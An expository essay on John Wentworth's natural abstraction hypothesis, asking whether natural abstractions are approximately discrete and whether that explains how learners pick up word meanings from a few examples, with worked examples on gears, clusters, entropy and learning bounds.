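# Are natural abstractions discrete, and would that explain how two minds share word meanings?

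## What is a natural abstraction?

An abstraction is a summary of part of the world that discards most of the detail and keeps what someone needs for certain predictions. A street map leaves out trees, parked cars and house colours, but a driver can still use it to find the quickest route. A natural abstraction is one that a wide range of minds would come to use because of how the world is structured. The concept of a tree is a common candidate. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), developed the idea from 2020 onwards in essays on LessWrong, an online forum. If people divide the world into the same categories before they speak, that might explain the old puzzle of how two of them come to mean the same thing by a word.

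### The rotating gear

Wentworth's standard illustration, from his essay *Anatomy of a Gear*, is a metal gear turning in a gearbox. An atom-by-atom description of the gear's motion would need three numbers for each atom's velocity, and a speck of iron a millimetre across contains something like 10^20 atoms. An engineer who wants to know how the gearbox will behave ignores nearly all of this detail and writes down one number, the gear's rotation speed.

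An observer can estimate the gear's rotation speed from any small patch of the metal. Each atom's motion is the sum of a drift, caused by the turning of the gear, and a thermal jitter in a random direction. Averaging over the patch cancels the jitter and leaves the drift, v. If the patch is at distance r from the axle, the rotation speed is ω = v / r. For example, if a patch 2 centimetres from the axle drifts at 10 centimetres per second, the gear is turning at 5 radians per second, or a little under one full turn per second. The observer can then work out, without looking, that a patch on the far side, 4 centimetres from the axle, must be drifting at about 20 centimetres per second.

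A single atom is no use for this, because at room temperature an iron atom jitters at a few hundred metres per second, which swamps a drift of a few centimetres per second. Neighbouring atoms jostle each other, so their motions are correlated, but these correlations typically die away over a short distance. Nearly all the information in a patch is therefore relevant only nearby. The rotation speed captures the part that is relevant to distant patches or to the next gear. Wentworth came to describe this kind of information as redundant, because many separate places each carry it, and an observer who loses sight of one patch can recover it from another.

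The summary works for a broad range of questions but not all of them. For example, the sound an object makes when a hammer hits it depends on how its parts vibrate. Cloth moves in too many ways for a short description to capture its motion, but examining one corner is still a good way to tell what the rest is made of. Chemists can describe a well-stirred liquid with a few concentrations, but they need more information if oil is floating on water.

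Everyday objects mostly behave like the gear. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth gave the example of the water bottle beside him. It contains around 10^24 particles, but six numbers fix its position and orientation. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the lid might be open or closed. Wentworth allowed a few more numbers for the lid, but the total was still a couple of dozen at most.

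### Why minds with different aims might use the same summaries

Most of what happens in one place leaves no usable trace in another. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of a tree. The exact positions of its molecules affect the surrounding air, which affects whoever is looking at the tree, but the random motion of the air molecules in between drowns out the signal. The causal connection still exists, but nobody can use it for prediction without tracking every molecule along the way.

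A forester, a squirrel and a surveyor want different things from the tree, but each deals with it from some distance in space or time and can use only facts that are still available at that distance, such as its location and height. Limited memory is another reason to rely on a few such facts. A computer with unlimited capacity could simulate every molecule in the forest and wouldn't need a concept of trees. Brains and practical machines have far less capacity, so they benefit greatly from a short summary that they can use for many predictions.

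The same limit applies to action as to prediction. A mind can change something far away only through influences that persist over that distance, so on Wentworth's account, the quantities worth knowing about are also the ones worth controlling.

He supports the part about distance with a mathematical result he calls the telephone theorem, after the party game in which players pass a whispered message down a line. In a chain of places where each affects only the next, the amount of information about the start can never increase from link to link. It also cannot fall below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible. Any information left by then passes from link to link almost perfectly intact. The theorem describes what happens as distance grows without limit, but real minds work over finite distances.

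"Far away" also depends on direction. Filan described a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting a television programme and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth replied that each signal is a natural abstraction within the cone of air that carries it, just as a gear's rotation speed is mostly a fact about the gear and of little use to someone outside the gearbox.

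The argument is weakest for minds that act only over short distances. A bacterium living in the bark depends on details that the forester never encounters. Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that people mostly don't care about agents whose efforts reach no further than a cubic centimetre. It is reasonable to leave such agents out, but doing so narrows the range of minds that we should expect to agree.

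### The hypothesis in three parts

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims, which McDougall (2021) sets out in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* using Wentworth's names. Abstractability is the claim that most systems have compact summaries, which capture the information that matters far away in far fewer numbers than a full description of the system would take. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds will learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

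Some of these claims could be true without the others. The world might be full of compact summaries, with each kind of mind using different ones. Or minds might converge on many summaries while some concepts remain unique to humans. "Justice" seems less likely than "tree" to be a natural abstraction, because it may depend heavily on human social instincts.

Wentworth ran an early test of abstractability in April 2021. He simulated a random network in which each variable was a weighted sum of the variables feeding into it, plus noise, and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. Between 3 and 10 numbers, depending on how one counts, captured the relationship between the two regions. This is some evidence for compactness, at least in an artificial system with simple arithmetic. The simulation could not test human-compatibility, since people have no concepts for the parts of a random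 network.

Convergence is harder to define because it depends on which minds count. When Filan asked about this, Wentworth said that his mathematics did not yet address the question. By 2023 his working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include brains shaped by evolution and neural networks trained through many small adjustments. Until someone defines the class more precisely, a defender of the hypothesis can dismiss any mind that lacks an expected abstraction as an exception.

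The claim also has a stronger and a weaker version, a distinction McDougall takes from John Maxwell's comment on Wentworth's work. The stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis" is that a given subject has one definitive abstraction, which humans and AI systems will both arrive at. The weaker "useful abstraction hypothesis" is that there are a finite number of good abstractions, few enough that an AI system that tries plenty of them has a good chance of finding the ones people use. Evidence that two cultures divide a subject differently would count against the stronger hypothesis and much less against the weaker one.

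### Concepts as clusters of similar things

Rotation speed describes one object, while a word like "robin" covers millions. Years before Wentworth took up the subject, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated how such concepts work with a space that has one axis for every property an object could have, from mass, volume and colour down to the individual letters of its DNA. He called this space "thingspace", and every object is a single point in it. On the mass and volume axes alone, robins fall along a narrow line, since heavier robins are usually bigger. On all the axes together, they form a tight cluster. Sparrows and pigeons form other clusters nearby, and penguins and ostriches lie further out.

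On this view the clusters exist first, and people form concepts that roughly follow them. Definitions are rougher than these concepts. "Feathered flying things" is a serviceable definition of birds, even though penguins don't fly, because it leads a listener to the right region of the space. A person who gives this definition will still call a penguin a bird, because they apply the word using a different representation, their intuitive concept. McDougall compares a cluster to a bell-shaped cloud of points. No box drawn around the cloud will contain every point, but its mean and covariance describe it precisely. The mean gives the cloud's centre, and the covariance gives how widely the points spread and which properties vary together.

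These statistics summarize a cluster much as rotation speed summarizes a gear's motion. Someone who has weighed a few hundred robins knows roughly what robins weigh and how much their weights vary, and a different few hundred would have given nearly the same figures. Weighing one more robin would add almost nothing to what they can predict about a robin on the other side of the country. The analogy is imperfect because a single robin is a much noisier guide to robins in general than a patch of metal is to the speed of its gear. Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* apply the same clustering picture to language, with trees, pencils and apples as examples.

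A weakness of this picture is that the distance between two birds depends on how much weight each property gets. Yudkowsky imagined a measure of distance that matches human judgements of similarity as well as possible, but a different measure might merge two clusters or split one. Convergence therefore requires clusters that also appear under the measures other minds would use, and a cluster that is obvious to humans might not.

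### Latent variables, priors, bits and entropy

With four terms from probability and information theory, we can ask how many concepts a learner has to choose among and how quickly examples can determine the choice.

A latent variable is a quantity that an observer doesn't observe directly but infers to explain what they do observe. If three thermometers in a room read 20.9, 21.0 and 21.2 degrees, the room's temperature is the latent variable that explains why they nearly agree, and each thermometer's error explains the small differences. A gear's rotation speed is also a latent variable for an observer who sees only atoms.

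A learner's prior is the set of probabilities they give to the possible answers before seeing any examples. Suppose a child hears the new word "apple" while her father nods towards a table with a piece of fruit in a bowl on a red cloth. Anything in her model of the world that she could attach the word to is a candidate meaning. She might start by giving 60% to the fruit, 30% to the bowl and 10% to the cloth.

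A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a friend has picked one of eight cards at random, you can find it with three questions, because each answer can halve the number of cards left, from eight to four to two to one. Finding the card therefore takes 3 bits. In general, k bits can single out one of 2^k possibilities, so 20 bits are enough for about a million.

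Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability p of each possibility by log₂(1/p) and adds up the results:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. Before her father gives a second example, the child's uncertainty about "apple" is about 1.30 bits. Without her prior, it would be 1.58 bits, because she would think the fruit, the bowl and the cloth equally likely.

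### From convergence to discreteness

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said his interest in abstraction came from biology. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations for it contain no beliefs or goals. He wanted a principled way to get from the equations to the description. He reasoned that an agent is itself an abstraction, since the laws of physics contain no boundary between a creature and its surroundings.

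The forum's *Natural Abstraction* index page dates his general essay on abstraction to June 2020 and *Alignment By Default*, which uses the phrase "natural abstraction", to August 2020. In April 2021 he announced a project to test the hypothesis, which he regarded as mainly a claim about the world that nobody yet had the tools to check. The index also lists work from December 2023 onward on "natural latents", latent variables that meet two further mathematical conditions.

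Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the whole programme in March 2023 and broke it into smaller claims, separating convergence from discreteness. Convergence means that most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. Two minds' subsets may overlap only in part, since someone who has never seen snow, for example, may have no concept of it. This leaves open whether the abstractions are distinct or shade into each other, so that two people could have slightly different concepts of snow. In a 2021 forum exchange, Wentworth had said that natural abstractions are distinct, with little variation within each and wide gaps between them.

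## What does it mean to say that natural abstractions are approximately discrete?

Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. If he is right, two people's concepts of a tree can differ a little, but they are much closer to each other than either is to the nearest other concept, such as that of a bush.

### Wentworth's claim

Wentworth made the claim in the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), the post that announced his project. One commenter had argued that people's concepts depend on their tasks and tools. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators follow their progress by picturing a third island, sometimes imaginary, and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. If concepts adapt to purposes this way, a small change of purpose might produce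 a small change of concept.

Wentworth agreed that purposes matter, but only to which abstractions a mind uses. An alien who observed Earth and cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees, but a mind that has the concept has roughly the same one as everybody else. "There is no continuum of tree-like abstractions," he wrote. Similarly, he argued that one person may divide snow more finely than another, but two people will not have intuitive concepts of snow that are arbitrarily close yet different.

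The claim matters to him because he wants to use it to specify human concepts. The post says that if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it should be possible to do this "precisely and unambiguously". Convergence alone would not be enough, because many minds could converge on the same range of a continuum but each settle at a different point within it. If human concepts belong to a fixed set of separate options, someone could specify what "tree" means without first working out everything that people value.

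New knowledge about trees doesn't have to produce a new concept either. When people first looked at wood under a microscope and found cells, they kept their concept of a tree and added a fact to it, rather than concluding that trees were really "cell-trees". A botanist and a child can therefore share the concept of a tree even though the botanist knows far more about trees.

### A blend of speed and temperature

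The 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrates what the claim rules out with the rotating gear. A gear has a rotation speed and a temperature, and most people would think of these as two separate quantities. But a mind could instead track a single blended quantity:

speed^a × temperature^b

The exponents a and b can be any real numbers, so varying them gives a continuous family of abstractions, each of which keeps slightly different information about the gear.

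Most of these blends are not very useful. Suppose a gear turns at 5 radians per second and has a temperature of 300 kelvin. With a and b both equal to 1, the blend is 1,500. A gear turning at 4 radians per second with a temperature of 375 kelvin also gives 1,500. The two gears would drive their neighbours at different speeds, so a mind that knew only the blend could not predict what the rest of the gearbox would do.

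Blends that are mostly speed are harder to dismiss. If a is 1 and b is 0.01, heating the gear from 300 to 375 kelvin changes the blend by only about 0.2%, so a mind that used it in place of speed would rarely go wrong. Making b smaller brings the blend as close to speed as one likes. If Wentworth is right, these near-duplicates shouldn't be natural abstractions.

Redundancy does not exclude blends of speed and temperature, because an observer who can estimate both from any small patch of the gear can also calculate any blend of them from that patch. The review therefore treats redundancy as necessary but not sufficient for a natural abstraction. A more promising way to exclude the blends is to look at what each quantity affects. The motion of the next gear depends on speed, and the warming of the nearby air depends mostly on temperature. Any nonzero value of b adds error when predicting the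 next gear's motion. A learner that keeps correcting its errors should therefore move b towards zero, although with limited data it may stop slightly short.

A mind could also track two blends of speed and temperature at once. If it knows that speed times temperature is 1,500 and that speed divided by temperature is 1/60, it can multiply the two figures to get the square of the speed, 25, and from that work out both the speed and the temperature. It has the same information as a mind that tracks the two quantities separately, but in a less convenient form. Whether it has "the concept of speed" depends on whether a concept is the information a mind holds or the form in which it holds it. Wentworth's claim is easier to defend if it is about information. If it is about form, every change of units creates a new concept, and because a unit can be any size, there is a continuum of concepts.

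### Discrete values, sharp boundaries and finite sets

A discrete set of abstractions can include quantities that vary continuously. Temperature can take any value between 20 and 21 degrees, but the concept of temperature is still distinct from the concept of speed. Similarly, societies have measured distance in metres, yards and cubits, and could have chosen any other length as their unit, but these are all units of the same quantity.

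Categories can be discrete even if their boundaries are blurry. Two hills may merge so gradually that nobody can say where one ends, but walkers will still agree that there are two hills and where the summits are. Similarly, people can share the concepts of a tree and a bush but be unsure what to call a large hazel.

The commenter who described the navigators also gave an example from property law. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, the law changed so that owners could not forbid flights overhead. The commenter thought that the concept of ownership had changed to suit a new purpose. In Wentworth's view, the old rule was a poor definition of a concept that people already had, and aeroplanes exposed the fault. This is plausible, but one could say the same about almost any apparent change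 in a concept. Testing it would require evidence about the intuitive concept that doesn't come from the definition, such as how people judged particular cases before the rule changed.

A concept can also have a sharp boundary without being discrete. A person legally becomes an adult at 18 in Ontario and at 19 in British Columbia. Both boundaries are exact to the day, but a legislature could have picked any age in between, so there is a continuum of almost identical definitions of "adult".

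A discrete set can be infinite. The whole numbers go on for ever, but each is a full unit away from the next. A finite set can still be crowded. From across a room, most people could not distinguish neighbouring shades on a paint chart with 2,000 shades.

### The palette objection

Another commenter doubted that concepts could be discrete at all. Suppose someone wants to transmit a picture of a dog using only 100 colours, and chooses the palette that minimizes the squared error between the transmitted picture and the original. The palette will change slightly if they measure error by hue, saturation and lightness instead of by red, green and blue. It will also change slightly if they use a cruder algorithm that picks the colours one at a time, if the picture shows a slightly different dog, or if the same dog has turned its head. The commenter argued that concepts should likewise vary continuously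 with a mind's values, methods of thinking, experience and senses.

Wentworth answered that the important words were "slightly different". His example was a set of points in six clumps, arranged in two rows of three. Different clustering methods will put the centres of the clumps in slightly different places, but each method will arrive at one of a few arrangements. Some will find all six clumps, others will find the two rows or the three columns, and a poor method might put everything into one cluster. The possible arrangements don't vary continuously from six clusters to one.

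Part of this reply is trivially true, because the number of clusters is always a whole number. The reply also depends on methods that find the same number of clusters putting them in the same places. They will if the points form six tight clumps. But suppose the points are spread evenly over a disc, and each method has to divide them into two groups. The best division is a straight cut through the centre, and every direction is equally good. There is therefore a continuum of best solutions, and two methods could cut at different angles even though both find exactly two clusters.

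Wentworth's reply therefore works when the data contain gaps. A photograph of a dog probably contains few, because the shades of its fur blend into one another, so a palette has to divide them somewhere. The commenter and Wentworth may both be right about their own examples. They disagree about whether the things people have words for are more like the clumps or the shades of fur.

### Measuring the spread against the gap

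One way to make "approximately" precise is to compare two distances. The spread is how far apart different minds' versions of the same concept typically are, and the gap is the distance from that concept to the nearest other one. The spread doesn't measure variation among the things the concept covers, such as differences in weight between individual robins.

For example, suppose two species of bird form separate clusters along some measured property. Each cluster is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of its birds are within 1 unit of its mean. The two means are 10 units apart. Two learners each observe their own random sample of 100 birds from each species and calculate the average for each species.

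The average of 100 birds has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. The difference between two independent averages has a standard deviation of

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

The learners' estimates of the same species' mean will therefore typically differ by about 0.14, while the two species' means are 10 apart, which is about 70 times as far. The learners will also agree on the species of nearly every bird, since only about one in 3.5 million is closer to the other species' mean.

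With more data, the learners' estimates would be closer together, typically about 0.014 apart with 10,000 birds each. But some differences would remain however much data they had. A learner that minimizes squared error will summarize a cluster by its mean, while one that minimizes absolute error will use the median, and these differ when the cluster is lopsided. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 1 and tails off exponentially on one side, its mean and median are about 0.31 apart. This is the palette objection in one dimension. Wentworth can accept that the spread needn't shrink to zero, because 0.31 is small compared with a gap of 10.

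The claim is harder to defend when the clusters are close together. Two equal bell-shaped clusters with a standard deviation of 1 merge into a single peak when their means are no more than 2 apart. If the means are at −m and +m, the curvature of the combined distribution halfway between them has the same sign as m² − 1, so the curve dips in the middle and has two peaks only when m is greater than 1. When the means are exactly 2 apart, about 16% of the birds are closer to the other cluster's mean than to their own.

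At that point one learner might find two species and another only one, with its centre halfway between the two. The centres they find would differ by a whole unit instead of 0.14. A learner with a lot of data could still detect two clusters from the flattened top of the curve, but only by assuming that each cluster is bell-shaped. A learner that made a different assumption could reasonably reach a different answer.

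Discreteness measured this way is a matter of degree, and it can hold for some concepts but not others. Wentworth did not say how large the ratio of gap to spread has to be. The 2023 review says only that the ambiguity should be small enough that different natural abstractions don't blend into each other.

### Minds with too little memory

Limited capacity may be another source of spread, alongside noisy data and different error measures. Another commenter on the 2021 post pointed out that even a compact summary of a system might be too large for a mind to use. A mind that can't keep the whole summary must discard part of it, and which part will depend on what it cares about. The commenter suggested that concepts formed this way may be less unique.

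For example, a mind with plenty of memory can keep track of both grip strength and arm strength, while a smaller one may have to combine them into a single number, "strength". Suppose this number must be a weighted sum of the two, both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The mind picks the weights that let it estimate both quantities with the least total squared error, counting each error according to its importance. If both matter equally, it weights grip and arm equally. If grip has 60% of the importance, the best summary weights grip about 1.8 times as heavily as arm, and at 70%, about 3.4 times. Every ratio in between is best for some mind, so the possible concepts of strength form a continuum.

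If the two quantities are uncorrelated, the best single number is instead whichever quantity matters more, with no contribution from the other. As the importance of grip falls from just above 50% to just below it, the best summary switches abruptly from grip alone to arm alone. A gear's speed and temperature may be closer to this case, at least if the gearbox is oiled well enough that friction barely heats the gear. If so, even a mind with room for only one number would have no reason to blend them. But many of the properties people care about are correlated, and for these the need to save memory can produce the kind of blend that discreteness excludes.

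### Too many similar abstractions

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, raised a related problem. In *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short posts, Steiner (2022) argued that there are too many natural abstractions. According to the 2023 review, his concern is that many of them may be very similar, which would make them less useful for alignment. The next post, *Take 5* (Steiner, 2022), describes natural abstractions as patterns so convenient and useful that most "right-thinking" agents will learn to use them. Many patterns could meet that standard.

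An AI system that learns "what Ann wants" might learn what she asks for, what she would choose if she saw all the options, or what she would approve of after thinking it over. Each helps to predict Ann's behaviour, and on an ordinary day all three match. If the system learned one when its designers meant another, perhaps nobody would notice until an unusual case came up.

Whether discreteness answers Steiner depends on how strong a version of it is true. Wentworth wrote that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another. A weak reading is that each abstraction is isolated, meaning it has some empty space around it, however little. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are isolated in this sense, but the distance from 1/n to the next number is 1/(n(n + 1)), which shrinks toward zero as n grows.

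Suppose a set of abstractions were spaced like these numbers, and different minds' versions of each one had a spread of 0.01. The gap between 1/9 and 1/10 is about 0.011, barely larger than the spread. The gap between 1/10 and 1/11 is about 0.009, and later gaps are smaller still. Only the first few abstractions would be clearly distinct, and infinitely many others would be too close together to tell apart. Ruling out Steiner's crowd of near-duplicates requires a minimum gap across the whole set that is comfortably larger than the spread.

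*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a reply on the same forum, argues that some abstractions are more natural than others, because more learning algorithms favour them and because they are easier to find in an efficient model of the world. An AI system would probably use the most natural of several similar candidates. The post suggests that, for human values, the most natural abstraction would be a minimal version of the ideal values rather than the ideal values themselves. A commenter objected that this seemed to concede the problem, since the system would learn something other than the values people wanted it to have.

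Ranking abstractions also doesn't determine how closely different learners will agree. Suppose the usefulness of a concept falls with the square of its distance from the best version, and reaches zero at a distance of 1. A concept 0.1 away is then only 1% less useful. Learners that stop improving once they are within 1% of the best could settle on any concept up to 0.1 away. *Take 5* gives a reason to expect neural networks to stop early. Once a network has found one way to solve a problem, a second way does not improve its score, so training has little tendency to produce it.

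Even with a large minimum gap between abstractions, there could still be very many of them. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties can be combined in more than a million ways, and each combination differs from every other by at least one property. A learner could easily tell any two of these categories apart, but it would still have to work out which of the million a speaker meant.

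## How would discreteness let someone learn a word from a few examples?

Children seem to need very few examples to work out which of many possible categories a speaker means. Wentworth describes an adult who points at a cow and says "cow". A toddler then points at a different cow and asks "cow?", and the adult smiles and nods. *What does it take to learn a word* reports that early research suggested children could link a new word to the right thing after a single exposure.

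In the 2021 exchange, Wentworth presented learning a word from a few examples as a concrete consequence of discreteness. One person can work out what another means without a vast number of examples, and he thought this was possible only if there are relatively few things a word could mean. He and his collaborator David Lorell gave a fuller version of the argument in 2024, based on counting the possible meanings.

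### Good days for tennis

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* borrows an example from a machine learning textbook. A learner wants to know which days someone considers good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy; the air warm or cold; the humidity normal or high; and the wind strong or weak. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day.

If any set of days could be the right one, there are 2^24 possible concepts, or about 16.8 million. Yudkowsky compares this with a learner that considers only simple rules, in which each attribute either must have a particular value or doesn't matter. "Sunny with a weak wind" is one such rule. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 of them, and the rule that no day is good brings the total to 109.

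Suppose the learner sees three examples. A sunny, warm, humid day with a strong wind is good. A rainy, cold, humid day with a strong wind is bad. A sunny, warm, humid day with a weak wind is good. Of the 109 simple rules, 16 fit the first example, 12 fit the first two and 6 fit all three. Under all six, any cold day without sun is bad, so the learner can classify seven kinds of day it has never seen.

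A learner that allows every set of days can't use the same examples to predict whether the word applies to an unseen day. About 2.1 million sets still fit the examples, and exactly half of them include any given unseen day. Even after the learner has seen 23 kinds of day, two sets remain, one that includes the last kind and one that doesn't, so it has to see every kind to learn the word.

The restriction that makes the simple learner fast also keeps it from learning some meanings. "Sunny or warm" is not among its 109 rules, so if the speaker means that, no number of examples will lead the learner to it.

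The difference between the two learners grows quickly with the number of attributes. With forty yes-or-no attributes, Yudkowsky calculates that 64 examples could identify a simple rule, provided each example eliminated half of the remaining rules. A learner that allowed every possible concept would have to see all 2^40 kinds of object, more than a trillion. He concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", meaning the assumptions a learner brings to the examples. In the tennis case, picking out one set of days takes 24 bits, but restricting the choice to simple rules leaves less than 7 bits for the examples to supply.

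### Counting the meanings of "apple"

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth applied the same count to a baby learning the word "apple". Suppose the baby's visual input at any moment is a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images, a number with 301,030 digits. A meaning for "apple" has to give a yes or a no for each image, so the number of possible meanings is

2^(2^1,000,000)

Picking out one of these at random would take 2^1,000,000 bits. By comparison, the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 essay *Natural Latents* repeats the calculation for a one-megabyte image, which has 8 million bits.

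Most of these images look like static and don't matter for learning the word "apple". Even if 99% of them were irrelevant, the remaining 1% would still require about 2^999,993 bits. Suppose instead that the word only has to be right for what a child sees in two years, at ten images a second for twelve hours a day. That is about 315 million images. If every way of sorting them were equally likely to be correct, the child would have to be told separately whether each image contains an apple.

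An adult who points at an apple also conveys more than a yes, because the choice of what to point at is informative. But a million-bit image can convey at most a million bits, so five examples could supply at most about five million, which is far too few.

### The argument in eight steps

The argument from word learning to natural abstractions can be set out as follows:

1. People learn roughly what a new word means from a handful of examples.
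2. A handful of examples can supply only a limited amount of information, at most a few million bits.
3. If every way of sorting visual scenes were an equally likely meaning, finding the right one would take about 2^1,000,000 bits.
4. Learners therefore favour some meanings heavily over others before they see any examples.
5. They do this by choosing from a relatively small set of candidate meanings.
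6. They form these candidates before they hear the word, by noticing patterns in what they observe.
7. A speaker and a learner have nearly the same candidates. Otherwise they would often attach the same word to different things.
8. They have nearly the same candidates, despite having seen different cows and different apples, because the world contains an approximately discrete set of natural abstractions and both of them have found it.

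### Concepts first, words second

Wentworth and Lorell propose that a child learns a word like "dog" in two stages. She first forms concepts from what she sees, without any words, and then attaches the word to one of them. They think that in the first stage she does "nearly all the work" of learning what dogs are.

Forming a concept without a word can look circular, because a learner needs to know what cows are typically like to tell which animals are cows, and needs to know which animals are cows to learn what they are typically like. Clustering algorithms deal with this by starting from a guess and using each answer in turn to improve the other.

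For example, suppose a child sees six animals in a farmyard, with heights of 35, 40, 45, 130, 140 and 150 centimetres. A simple algorithm can sort them into two groups, starting with 35 and 40 as initial guesses for the groups' typical heights. It puts each animal with the nearer guess, which leaves the shortest animal alone and the other five together. The average heights of these groups are 35 and 101. Sorting the animals again by these averages puts the three short animals in one group and the three tall ones in the other, with averages of 40 and 140. Another round changes nothing. Starting from any other pair of the six heights leads to the same two groups.

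Nobody has named an animal yet. If an adult points at one of the tall animals and says "cow", the child can correctly apply the word to the whole group, including the other two. One example is enough because she only has to decide between two groups.

A toddler has many more concepts than this and compares more than height. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the choice of properties often matters little, because dogs form a cluster whether one compares their faces, fur or barks. A commenter on *Natural Latents* added that children build new concepts out of old ones. A child learning "dog" already has concepts of animals, heads and legs, so she only needs to notice a few differences, such as size and ear shape.

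The second stage also requires the speaker's groups to match the learner's. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* illustrates this with two idealized learners that consider every computer program that could have produced their observations and favour the shorter ones. One is a customer in a foreign country who points at another patron's unfamiliar drink and orders the same. The other is the bartender, who points at a drawing on the menu to check, then serves the kind of drink the customer expected. Neither has a name for the drink, but they agree about which glasses contain the same kind. *Interoperable High Level Structures* also treats word learning as a coordination problem, in which a handful of examples is enough only if different minds have matching concepts.

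### How quickly examples eliminate candidates

Suppose a child has 100,000 concepts that a new word could refer to, more than the number of words most adults know. If each yes-or-no question eliminated half of the remaining concepts, she could find the right one in 17 questions, because 2^17 is 131,072.

Pointing can work much faster. Suppose each wrong concept covers one object in 1,000, independently of which other objects it covers. When an adult points at a cow, only about 100 of the 99,999 wrong concepts also cover that animal. A second cow reduces the expected number to about 0.1, so there is roughly a 90% chance that only the right concept is left. Each cow narrows the options about as much as ten yes-or-no answers, because 2^10 is about 1,000.

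In general, if there are N wrong concepts and each covers a fraction c of objects, the expected number left after k examples is

N × c^k

Making the set of candidates a thousand times larger therefore requires only one more example. A child with 100 million concepts would need three cows to bring the expected number of wrong candidates down to 0.1. So when Wentworth says there can't be many possible meanings, "many" must mean far more than the number of words in any language, since a handful of examples is enough to learn a word even with that many concepts.

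If the toddler still had a hundred wrong concepts left after seeing one cow, and chose at random between those and the right one, she would be wrong 99% of the time. She was right, so she must have had other clues. According to *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018), learners can use heuristics to narrow a word's likely meanings to a manageable number, then combine information from several uses of the word to remove the remaining uncertainty. For example, a child might assume that a new word refers to a whole animal rather than its tail. If such clues eliminated 99% of the wrong concepts before she saw any cows, one cow would leave about one wrong concept on average, and two cows would leave about 0.001.

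The set of candidates doesn't even have to be finite. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) models a learner who eliminates discrete meanings drawn from an infinite set. To see how this could work, suppose that one wrong meaning fits half of the situations in which people use a word, another fits a quarter, another an eighth, and so on for ever. If each situation is independent, the expected number of wrong meanings that fit k situations in a row is

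1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 for k = 2, and in general 1/(2^k − 1)

After five situations it is about 0.03. However, this method fails if a wrong meaning fits every situation in which people use the word.

### Dogs, dalmatians and animals

Wrong meanings of this kind are common, because many concepts contain others. Suppose an adult points at a dalmatian called Spot and says "dog" to a child. The word could mean Spot, dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the adult then points at a poodle and says "dog" again, the child can eliminate Spot and dalmatians. But every dog is an animal, so more examples of dogs will never eliminate "animal". The chance that "animal" covers the next example is 1, instead of one in 1,000.

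A commenter on *Natural Latents* gave a similar example in which the learner's surroundings are the problem. Someone who lives where firs are the only trees will form a concept that includes everything firs have in common. If a neighbour points at several firs and says "tree", the learner can't tell from those examples whether the word also covers acacias.

Another commenter was concerned that a learner might form too narrow a concept, such as a grey dog with three legs, because any group of dogs may share extra features. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no traits, each independently present in half of all dogs, and a candidate concept can require, forbid or ignore each trait. This gives 3^10, or 59,049, versions of "dog". A single dog fits 1,024 of them. On average, about 58 fit every dog seen after two dogs, 9 after three and 3 after four. Varied examples therefore eliminate these narrow concepts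 fairly quickly, but much more slowly than in the calculation with independent concepts.

The child needs different evidence to rule out a concept that is too broad. An adult might correct her when she calls a cat a "dog", or she could notice what the adult hasn't pointed at. Suppose one in ten of the animals she sees is a dog. If "dog" meant any animal and the adult chose examples at random, the chance that the first three would all be dogs would be 1 in 1,000. This reasoning works only if the adult's choices are roughly random, so it would fail in a kennel, where all the animals nearby are dogs.

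### A guarantee for the worst case

In the AXRP interview, Filan compared the natural abstraction hypothesis to an idea from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a learner's conclusions will hold for new cases. If a learner can reach only a few possible conclusions, and one of them is right, a conclusion that fits the examples will probably fit new cases too.

To put this in numbers, suppose there are N candidates and one of them is exactly right. Call a candidate bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of objects. The learner sees m random objects, and someone tells it whether the word applies to each. A bad candidate classifies any one of these correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than N bad candidates, so the probability that any of them gets every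 example right is less than

N × e^(−εm)

The learner wants this probability to be no more than some small number δ. Solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln N + ln 1/δ) / ε

If there are N = 100,000 candidates, and δ and ε are both 0.05, then ln N is about 11.5 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing their sum by ε gives about 290 examples. After that many, the learner can be at least 95% confident that any candidate that fits them all is right about at least 95% of objects.

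This is far more than a few examples, and the guarantee isn't very useful for a word like "cow". If one object in 1,000 is a cow, a learner who thinks nothing is a cow is right 99.9% of the time. Requiring an error rate of at most one in 10,000 raises the number of examples to about 145,000.

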